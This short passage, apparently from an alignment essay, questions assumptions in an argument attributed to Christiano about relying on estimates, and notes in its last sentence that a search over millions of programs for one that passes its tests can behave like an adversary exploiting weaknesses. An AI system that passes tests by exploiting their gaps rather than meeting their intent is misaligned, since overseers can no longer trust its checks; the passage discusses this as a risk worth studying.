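Accepting estimates also adds assumptions. Christiano's argument starts with an AI that already shares our values and is as good at estimating as we are. It also assumes that AI design generally involves no adversary looking for improbable weaknesses. A designer that searches millions of programs for one that passes its tests can act like such an adversary, even without intending to deceive anyone.
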